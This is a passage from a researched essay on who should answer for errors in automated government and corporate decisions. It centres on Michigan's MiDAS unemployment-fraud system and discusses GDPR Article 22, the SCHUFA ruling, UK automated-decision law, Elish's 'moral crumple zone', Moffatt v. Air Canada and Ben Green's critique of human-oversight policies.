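for every week, including the weeks when he had truthfully reported no earnings. In Michigan the average not only created a debt but also made an honest report look like a lie, and so helped to support an accusation of fraud.

The accusation was expensive because Michigan usually added a penalty of four times the overpayment. Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, received a notice in February 2015 that listed wages of exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. Identical wages for 13 weeks strongly suggest averaging. The agency calculated an overpayment of $362 a week for 13 weeks, or $4,706, and a penalty of $18,824.

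### What staff could see

People took part in some cases. Employees opened the fraud files of most, and possibly all, of the five claimants in the *Cahoo* case, and staff could issue findings themselves. But they used the same decision rules as the software and saw prepared data, sometimes without the records behind it.

*Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press report carried by Government Technology, uses agency records obtained by the newspaper to show that some data was lost when the agency moved old claims from its 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS. A consultant's report of May 2014 warned that documents supporting the transferred cases were often no longer available. New evidence could also be missing from MiDAS. Nathan Gazza faxed a form to the agency, which stored it in a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read, so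 an employee who looked only at the MiDAS record would have thought he had not replied.

Preparing data can also turn a disputed judgement into an ordinary database entry. Patti Jo Cahoo's former employer told the agency that she had left her job voluntarily, and her notice stated this as a fact. Workers and employers often disagree about whether someone quit or had little choice. "Fraud" also became an entry of this kind, although it could mean merely that someone had not answered a questionnaire.

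Other departments then relied on the entry. Nancy DeRocco asked the agency to waive her debt because she could not afford it. The agency replied that her debt "was established due to fraud, and therefore cannot be waived", according to Bridge Magazine. The head of the collections unit testified that she could not stop collection and had no part in deciding whether a finding was right, according to a second opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, from 2021. When people called her unit to dispute the finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service. Employees who prepared files for bankruptcy cases assembled the documents without checking them. Several people thus handled each case after the finding, but questioning it was not part of their jobs.

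### Action first, questions later

Jason Doss, a car worker, learned that the state considered him a fraudster when money disappeared from his pay in March 2015. He told Bridge Magazine that the agency said he owed $84,000, apparently for benefits from a job six years earlier, and that a judge had already ruled for him in an appeal over those payments. Robert Nevins found out by checking his bank account. Both men had to live on reduced wages while they tried to work out what they were accused of.

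The agency posted many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using, because the software searched claims going back to 2007. The agency sent others to old addresses. Michelle Davison phoned to update her address, but the agency did not resend her questionnaire. Claimants who did receive the notices of determination got two, which had the same title and form number but different contents. The first explained why the agency thought it had paid too much, but neither explained why it thought the claimant had acted deliberately.

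The evidence on notice is less one-sided than press accounts suggest. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found that the agency had sent questionnaires and notices to each of the four remaining claimants. All four had 30 days to object before the findings became final, and the agency took money from them only months or years later. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails, and Kristen Mendyk admitted that keeping her address current was her responsibility. The court did not decide whether the notices met constitutional requirements. Its findings show that these claimants had a formal chance to object, but not that the chance was much use to someone who never saw the letter or could not tell from it what to deny.

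In Michigan, as in Robodebt, the burden of proof moved to the claimant, and people could be found to have committed fraud simply because they did not respond. They had to show that they had not earned money in particular weeks, sometimes years earlier, and former employers often held the records that could prove it. Grifka had his pay stubs and a layoff notice from his union. He took them to the agency's office three times without success, and the state seized his federal tax refund of about $8,500 before returning his money.

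### The loss of experienced staff

*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that one stated aim of MiDAS was to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. An experienced examiner who doubts an averaged figure can call the employer to check. The cuts therefore plausibly led to more false findings, though no one has measured how many the departed staff would have prevented.

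There is some evidence that the old staff had acted as a check. The agency's consultant complained of a culture in which employees were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the penalty too harsh, and advised the agency to change this. Some real fraud may have gone unpunished, but when the penalty is four times the debt, reluctance to find fraud without good evidence is also a safeguard. The new decision rules included nothing to replace it.

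Some of the employees who stayed noticed the problem. Steve Gray, a law professor who represented claimants, told Bridge Magazine that employees had warned him in 2014 about the computer's decisions and were making no progress inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". People outside the agency had even less success. According to the claimants' complaint, the state's Auditor General found that the agency had left more than 90 per cent of calls to its help line unanswered.

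### Why appeals did not stop the errors

A successful appeal cancels one finding but does not usually change the step that produced it, because the judge has authority over the case, not the software. In April 2014 an administrative law judge threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, and wrote that it "resulted from a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". In July another judge wrote that MiDAS could not read the information claimants supplied. The automatic fraud findings continued until August 2015, more than 15 months after the Kester decision.

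Appeals also became slow. The number of cases waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People who missed the deadline to appeal could lose the right to have anyone consider the merits of their case. Kohl, a law professor who had represented claimants, reports in the case study *Automated Stategraft* that in 2024 the agency still treated findings that had not been appealed in time as final and was still taking money from some of those people.

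Australia had a similar weakness. Carney argues that its reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways for individuals to challenge automated decisions but neglected ways to prevent or deal with errors that affect everyone in the same position.

The agency's own records made the problem harder to see. A finding that nobody appealed stayed on file as fraud, whether the person was guilty, had moved house or had given up. Claimants resolved 4,955 of the fraud findings from the MiDAS period through appeals, while 62,784 went unappealed. If managers had counted only findings that judges overturned, the error rate could not have exceeded

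4,955 ÷ (4,955 + 62,784) ≈ 7 per cent,

even if every appeal had succeeded. When the agency eventually reviewed the unappealed findings, it reversed 70 per cent of them.

Meanwhile, the totals made the system look successful. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), annual fraud findings rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014, and the fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. A developer who trained a new model on these records would have a second problem, because the records include outcomes only for people the system had pursued, and many of the "fraud" labels record a failure to answer mail. The new model could learn to flag people who move often, and tests that used the same labels would miss the error, as they could have in Amsterdam.

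### How many of the findings were wrong

Several error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and writers often mix them up. They come from different groups of cases.

| When reported | Which fraud findings | Number reviewed | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Findings that claimants had appealed | Not given | 92% |
| December 2016 | Decided by computer, first batch | 22,427 | 93% |
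| May 2017 | Some staff involvement, interim count | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | Decided by computer, final count | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | 44% |

The 92 per cent figure comes from the state auditor, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). It covers people who contested their cases, and people with strong cases are more likely to do so. The well-known 93 per cent figure comes from the agency's own first review, which overturned 20,965 findings and upheld 1,462, according to Associated Press (2017). In 2019, the appeals court attributed this review to the Auditor General, apparently by mistake.

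The final count is in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It is compatible with the first if the agency reviewed the weakest cases early. Eighty-five per cent of 40,195 is about 34,166 reversals. If the first batch was part of this group, the other 17,768 cases produced about

34,166 − 20,965 = 13,201

reversals, a rate of 74 per cent. The agency did not say whether the groups overlapped in this way. It had put the number of cases with staff involvement at about 28,000 in May and gave it as 22,589 in August, so it seems to have reclassified some cases or changed how it counted them.

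The 85 per cent rate is the better summary of decisions by computer alone because it covers the larger group. Kohl states that MiDAS issued over 60,000 findings with a 93 per cent error rate, but this combines the rate from the first batch with the total from the final count. Those figures would mean about 56,000 false findings, whereas the agency overturned 43,928, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, from the state's small business association (SBAM).

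A reversal means that the agency could not support its accusation of fraud, which is a serious failure, but the claimant may still have owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. These people may have owed a repayment, but not the penalty. In other cases, the averaged wages were the only evidence, and the agency reversed the finding because it could not show when the person had worked.

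### Whether human involvement halved the error rate

The drop from 85 to 44 per cent may be some evidence for human review, but it isn't strong evidence, because the agency chose which cases to refer to an investigator instead of assigning them at random. It may have referred those with more evidence of fraud. These cases also involved contact with the claimant, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The improvement might have come from asking people for their side of the story, and a well-designed form could do part of that without an investigator.

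The two groups are also not clearly separate. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but the system's log listed the key steps under "batch", its term for automatic processing, and showed that they took place within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the agency counted many cases like hers as human decisions, the 44 per cent is weaker evidence of what an attentive person can do.

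Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) offers a better clue, because it gives the reasons for reversal. Partway through its review, the agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings that involved staff, and 72 per cent of these reversals, or about 4,948, resulted from the averaging of quarterly wages. Without them, the reversal rate would have been about 13 per cent. In most of the reversed cases, then, staff had let through the same upstream error as the software, as one would expect if they saw an averaged figure and were told to treat it as evidence. This suggests that adding a person helps much less when that person receives the same prepared data as the software, though only an experiment with comparable cases could show how much less.

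### Technological due process and its costs

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), published five years before MiDAS began, the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron described much of what would go wrong. American law protects people in two main ways when an agency uses its power. The public can usually comment on a general rule before the agency adopts it, and a person to whom the agency applies the rule can expect notice and a hearing. Citron argued that automated systems weaken both. A programmer who translates a policy into code may change it, and so make a new rule that nobody could comment on. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. The people affected encounter such a rule only in their own cases, where officials tend to trust the computer.

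Michigan's rule that an unanswered questionnaire proves intent is a good example, although the agency's staff wrote it and the programmers only encoded it. Citron recommended that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that notices can give real reasons. She wanted hearing officers to explain how much they had relied on a computer's result, and agencies to test their software and make its code public. She also argued that agencies should not automate decisions that call for judgement, and a finding about someone's state of mind surely does.

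The usual objection to such safeguards is that they take time and cost money, and Michigan had reason to care about both. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor had found it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. Courts also consider cost when they apply the test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the person's interest and the risk of error against the burden that more procedure would place on the government.

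The objection is a weak argument against better notices, because printing a few more lines would have cost almost nothing. The agency already had the employer's report and knew the disputed weeks and the possible penalty. Its consultant had advised it to put such information on the questionnaire and to make clear that a reply was required. The agency left this out of its new form, although the earlier questionnaires had given some facts about the accusation.

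A hold, which stops any money from moving until a person has checked the finding, costs more. The consultant had recommended a similar arrangement, in which the software would propose decisions and an examiner would review them. If each of the 40,195 computer-decided cases had needed two hours of an examiner's time, the reviews would have taken 80,390 hours, or about 24 full-time employees over the 22 months, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. Two hours may be too low, since the agency found it difficult to get weekly wage figures from employers. But even three times as many examiners would have equaled less than a fifth of the more than 400 jobs the agency had cut.

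If a criminal is drawing benefits under a stolen identity, each week's payment may be gone for good, so there is a case for stopping payments first and asking questions quickly afterwards. But much of MiDAS's work concerned benefits that had ended years before. Waiting another month in those cases would have made a great deal of difference to people like Doss while barely affecting the state's chances of recovering the money.

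The most expensive remedy is to correct every affected case once someone finds a faulty step, but it also reaches people who never appealed. In Michigan, they made up more than nine in ten of the cases. The state reviewed the unappealed findings under pressure from a member of Congress, federal regulators and a lawsuit. The review took until August 2017, two years after the automatic findings stopped, and led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. Cheaper checks earlier would have avoided part of the review's cost. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies, and has cut the maximum penalty from four times the overpayment to an equal amount.

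## The view that the reviewing human should answer

Michigan has banned fraud findings based solely on a computer's comparison of records, so an employee now has to decide whether someone committed fraud. One argument for holding that employee responsible for a wrong finding is that he or she had the file and could have stopped the error. European and British laws on automated decisions also rely on a reviewing human, though they place the legal duties on the organisation. Critics reply that reviewers often take the blame for systems they barely control.

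### The case for the view

Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires someone who can explain a decision and face consequences. Software can now generate explanations and respond to objections, but nobody can discipline or dismiss it. A clerk can listen to Pell, admit that the figure looks odd, and lose their job for ignoring her. Even the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, the best-known critic of blaming operators, considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019).

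The clerk is also the last person who can prevent the harm. Programmers and managers made the earlier choices, but none of them is looking at Pell's file when the office confirms her debt. A duty to step in does not depend on having caused the danger. A lifeguard has to help a struggling swimmer whatever the cause, and on this view a reviewer has a similar duty to the people whose cases he or she approves.

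Several professions already work this way. Under American aviation rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this, even though software controls most of a modern flight. A doctor answers for a prescription based on a laboratory's test, and a judge answers for a ruling that an assistant drafted. A doctor may have to pay damages, whereas a judge mainly has to give reasons that a higher court can reject. But all three can refuse to go ahead. A pilot can stay on the ground, and a doctor can order a second test.

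Finally, a person who has to sign a decision has a motive to check it. Some evidence for this comes from Michigan, where examiners had been reluctant to find fraud when they thought the penalty was too harsh.

### Article 22 and the controller's duties

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, put forward a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

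These duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, not on the employee who reviews a case. The law thus treats the reviewer as a safeguard and holds the organisation responsible if that safeguard is missing. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of some systems.

In 2026, the Dutch data protection regulator fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that had received the drivers' complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch regulator's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed such decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber disputes part of this account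 and says it never automated permanent deactivations (Reuters, carried by Euronext). It has appealed, and no court has made a final ruling (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 leaves an obvious loophole, because an organisation can have software produce a score and an employee sign the result, then argue that a human decided. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

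SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates the probability that a person will repay a loan by comparing that person with others who share certain characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal the factors or their weights. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

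The EU court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. The last condition depended on how lenders behaved, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Because the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the EU court concluded that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

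The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks the information. A bank employee facing OQ would, much like Pell's clerk, see a figure on a screen and have no way of knowing how someone else had produced it.

The ruling makes it harder for an organisation to avoid responsibility by placing a human at the end of a decision chain, but how widely it applies is uncertain. An analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact about the banks. The court did not say how often staff would have to depart from a score for it not to count as a decision. The rate of agreement is also a poor test by itself, because employees who follow an accurate score 98 per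 cent of the time could be checking every case or none.

### Meaningful human involvement in British law

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement. Parliament set a much lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the rules on entirely automated decisions if a human merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result.

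The Act also makes automation easier. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" that took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it informs people and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

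The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance in March 2026 on what makes involvement meaningful. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
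- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to review every decision before the organisation applies it, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as review. In one of the ICO's examples, an attendance system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO considers this review meaningful, but the manager could still warn a punctual employee if the clock is wrong and the review covers only what the clock recorded.

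The guidance was still forthcoming in November, according to the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026). The ICO found that many employers who automate recruitment probably make decisions with no meaningful human involvement, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*.

If Pell lived in Britain, a benefits office could argue that none of these safeguards apply to her. Under the ICO's draft, a system that only applies a rule already set by a human does not make a decision of its own, as when a shop's till rejects certain payment cards. The office could claim that its formula is also such a rule. That argument is weak, because spreading a yearly income over 26 fortnights is a guess about when Pell earned it, but the draft does not rule it out.

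The other, stranger feature is that the safeguards for automated decisions apply only where meaningful human involvement is absent. If a well-trained clerk carefully reviewed Pell's case before the notice went out and still missed the averaging, Pell would have fewer rights under these provisions than if nobody had looked. She could still appeal to a tribunal, but she would lose the specific right to have a human reconsider the decision.

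### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and this person absorbs blame in a way that protects the technology's reputation. Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because the system's design contributes to it. Software handles the routine work, and the operator has to take over when something unusual happens, often at the last minute and out of practice. If the software hands over control as its designers intended, only the operator appears to have failed.

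Her first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off water to part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators could control the emergency pumps but had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from a tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water, and switched the pumps off. More than a third of the reactor's core melted.

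A presidential commission found systemic problems and recommended paying more attention to how operators interact with control rooms. But it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor, and the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in an early headline. Elish points to the managers, who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

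In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computer stopped protecting the plane against stalling. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it to recover from the stall. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what the other was doing. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. French investigators listed the frozen sensors, the system's feedback, and the crew's training and responses among the causes. American news reports concentrated on the crew. Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones.

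The third case also involves Uber. In March 2018 a self-driving car that it was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road with her bicycle. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. A preliminary federal report found that the software had not recognised the pedestrian as a person. The self-driving mode had also disabled the car's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. The driver could have braked but was looking down, either at the system's monitoring screen or at her phone. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. By May 2019 the authorities had cleared Uber, but not the driver, of criminal liability, according to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019).

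These cases do not all support Elish equally well. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked essential information. The Air France pilots, as she concedes, had enough information to react, though the cockpit's design made that information hard to use. The safety driver's only job was to watch the road and the system, so some of the blame seems fair even if the job was badly designed. Elish also relies on selected, mostly American headlines and statements, and she studies how people perceive fault rather than how courts assign it.

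Elish's counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, suggests that crumple zones may be less common in benefits or credit than in transport. The machine displayed an error, so the technicians could not tell that it had delivered a dose, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. She notes that the overdoses became public almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already assigned fault. False debts also tend to emerge slowly. After the benefits scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, public criticism centred on ministers and agencies, not clerks.

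In mixed decisions, the blame may instead fall on someone outside the organisation. Elish mentions Google's self-driving cars, which other drivers often hit from behind. The company's reports blamed those drivers, although the cars' unusually cautious driving may have confused them. Michigan similarly took a claimant's failure to answer a questionnaire as proof of fraud, even if it had sent the questionnaire to an abandoned account.

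### What a reviewer needs in order to answer fairly

Defenders of the view can accept all this and reply that a moral crumple zone involves blame without control. A reviewer with the time, information and authority to correct a result has control and can fairly answer for it. This is a good reply, but it makes the reviewer's responsibility depend on what the organisation provides. Most of the conditions below follow the ICO's draft. The last comes from Michigan, where employees who had noticed the problem could not get anyone to fix it.

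| Condition | What the organisation has to provide | Pell's clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Review before the decision takes effect | No, because the notice has already gone out |
| Authority | Power to change the result without fear of a reprimand | Yes, if managers accept cancelled debts |
| Information | Original records, what the software did to them, and the person's own evidence | No, because the screen does not show the averaging or the job's start date |
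| Time | Long enough to request a missing record | Depends on how many clerks the office employs |
| Training | Knowledge of the mistakes the system tends to make | No, if managers never asked how it fills gaps |
| A way to report faults | Someone who has to investigate a problem that affects many cases | No, because the clerk can cancel only one debt |

It is easy to underestimate how long a review takes. A clerk who has to clear 50 disputes in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has nine minutes for each. Services Australia took most of a working day to recalculate one of the old debts.

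Regulators differ on how much information a reviewer should consider. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that when someone asks for human intervention, the reviewer should have the "original facts" that the system used and any evidence the person sends in. The Dutch regulator expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). This difference would matter for Pell because the date her job began was never an input, so under the ICO's approach her clerk would consider it only if she knew to mention it.

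### Errors the reviewer could not see

Errors made earlier in the process are hard for this view to handle because they can reach the reviewer looking like ordinary facts. Reviewers can still spot some of them in the file. An examiner who knew anything about hourly work should have wondered why the weekly wages in Khadija Cole's notice in Michigan were identical. It is fair to ask such an examiner to explain a decision to confirm the fraud finding.

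Pell's case is less clear. Her clerk can see both her yearly and fortnightly income, and could work out that one is exactly 26 times the other. But the clerk would need a reason to do the division, and would then need payslips to find out when Pell had worked. If the office had trained its clerks to look for averaging and given them time to request payslips, missing the error would be careless. Otherwise, most of the fault lies with the people who set up the review.

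Other errors are not visible to a reviewer who checks one case at a time. A doctor using the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied might notice that one patient was sicker than the score suggested, and could recommend that patient for extra care. But the doctor could not discover from one file that the algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. A reviewer who sees only the cases that software selected is in an even weaker position, because they never see the people it wrongly passed over.

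The argument that a signature encourages care also fails for such errors, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that one result in 20 is wrong, that a check reveals 80 per cent of the wrong results, and that one in four of the errors a reviewer confirms later comes to light. If the reviewer then pays a penalty of $1,000, each check saves the reviewer an average of

0.05 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 10

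dollars. A reviewer who cares only about the penalty will do a check that costs less than $10 in effort. If the check cannot reveal the error, the 0.8 becomes zero, and so does the saving, however large the penalty. A heavy penalty could even do harm, because a clerk who cannot tell true debts from false ones might protect himself or herself by cancelling all of them.

The reviewer can still be held responsible for describing the check honestly. If Pell's clerk signs a statement that her income is correct with no way to verify it, the clerk is at fault for giving a false assurance, even though someone else chose to average her income. The office could make the signature more informative by having the clerk list the records examined. Pell would then see that nobody had looked at her payslips.

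## The view that the organisation using the system should answer

Pell's clerk needed better information and more time to find the averaging error, and only the benefits office could have provided them. Many people conclude that the office should answer for the false debt. On this view, Pell doesn't have to work out which employee went wrong, because the office as a whole owes her an explanation and a remedy.

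### What the organisation controls and gains

The office chose how to look for overpayments, accepted the averaging, let notices go out unchecked and decided how many clerks to employ. The supplier may have influenced some of these choices, but only the office could have decided not to run the system.

The office also gains from automation. It pays fewer salaries, and it keeps the money whenever someone pays a false debt without arguing. Suppose the system leaves the office $5 million a year better off, while its errors cost claimants $8 million a year. The office would count the system as a success, although the office and claimants together are $3 million worse off. If the office has to compensate the claimants in full, it loses $3 million a year by running the system and has a reason to fix it or switch it off.

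The most practical reason to hold the organisation responsible is that it can repair the errors. A clerk can cancel one debt, and a tribunal usually decides one case, but the organisation holds the files of everyone whose income it averaged, so it can correct them all without waiting for each person to complain. It can also pay for errors on the scale of Robodebt, which hardly any individual official could do.

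### Vicarious and enterprise liability

Private law has long held employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. This is called *vicarious liability*. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist on a delivery, for example, the cyclist can sue the delivery company for compensation. The usual reasons for this rule are that the company directs the work, profits from it and is more likely than the employee to have the money to pay.

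This doctrine is of limited help to Pell because it requires a wrong by an employee. If the clerk acted reasonably on what the screen showed, the clerk did nothing wrong for the office to answer for, and an error by the software doesn't count because software is not an employee. Pell would then face the problem of many hands again, because her lawyer would have to show that someone else was careless, such as the manager who approved the averaging, or that the office itself ran its review badly.

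*Enterprise liability* is the broader idea that whoever runs an activity should bear the losses it typically causes, as a cost of doing business. In the American case *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened valves on the dry dock where it lay, and the flooding damaged both ship and dock. The prank served no government purpose, but Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because crew members coming and going past someone else's equipment were likely to damage it in some way, even if nobody could have predicted this one.

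False debts are similarly typical of matching incomplete records on a large scale. Enterprise liability also answers the excuse that a statistical model always makes some mistakes, because a developer or user that can predict the error rate can budget for the compensation. But courts and legislatures apply the idea only in certain areas, such as workplace injuries and some defective products. No general rule of this kind makes a public body pay for its wrong decisions.

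### The chatbot as a separate party

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but the same reply linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused the claim Moffatt made after his flight, although an employee conceded that the chatbot's words had been misleading.

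Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

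The case is a weak precedent, since the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. It was also easier than Pell's, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the wrong answer and could read the correct policy, whereas Pell sees only a figure for her debt. Rivers found the airline careless, so he did not have to decide whether it would have been liable without fault.

California has since barred the same excuse by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's share of the fault. The law removes one defence but does not create liability without fault, and the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.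 The statute might not cover Pell's formula, because it defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. This would hardly matter, because nobody could plausibly claim that a fixed formula had acted by itself.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*Moffatt* and AB 316 concern what happens after someone is harmed. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that public bodies should have to answer for a system before they use it. He surveyed 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on American tools that score risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the software's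 result, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

The first flaw Green finds is that these policies assume people can oversee automated decisions well, which they mostly cannot. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve everything. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London thought facial recognition matches were correct about three times as often as they were, and American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants to detain them instead. Requiring meaningful human involvement does not solve the problem either, because explaining a result can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

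The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system look safe enough to adopt, and then shifts the blame to frontline staff when it fails. Green's example is Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use the system.

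Green finds a related contradiction in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges' discretion to limit the program's influence, and it upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to justify those changes. Green adds that even perfect oversight would not answer some objections, such as that a government should not be using facial recognition to watch its citizens at all.

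### His two-stage alternative

Green calls his proposal "institutional oversight". In the first stage, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in a high-stakes decision must justify the use in writing. It must first ask whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning it would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. If not, the agency considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm needs careful testing for the task, open code and data, and a sound way to measure the outcome.

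| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it also needs evidence that they can. Green suggests running experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system, and continuing to monitor the system after its launch. The agency has to assume that human oversight will fail unless it can show otherwise.

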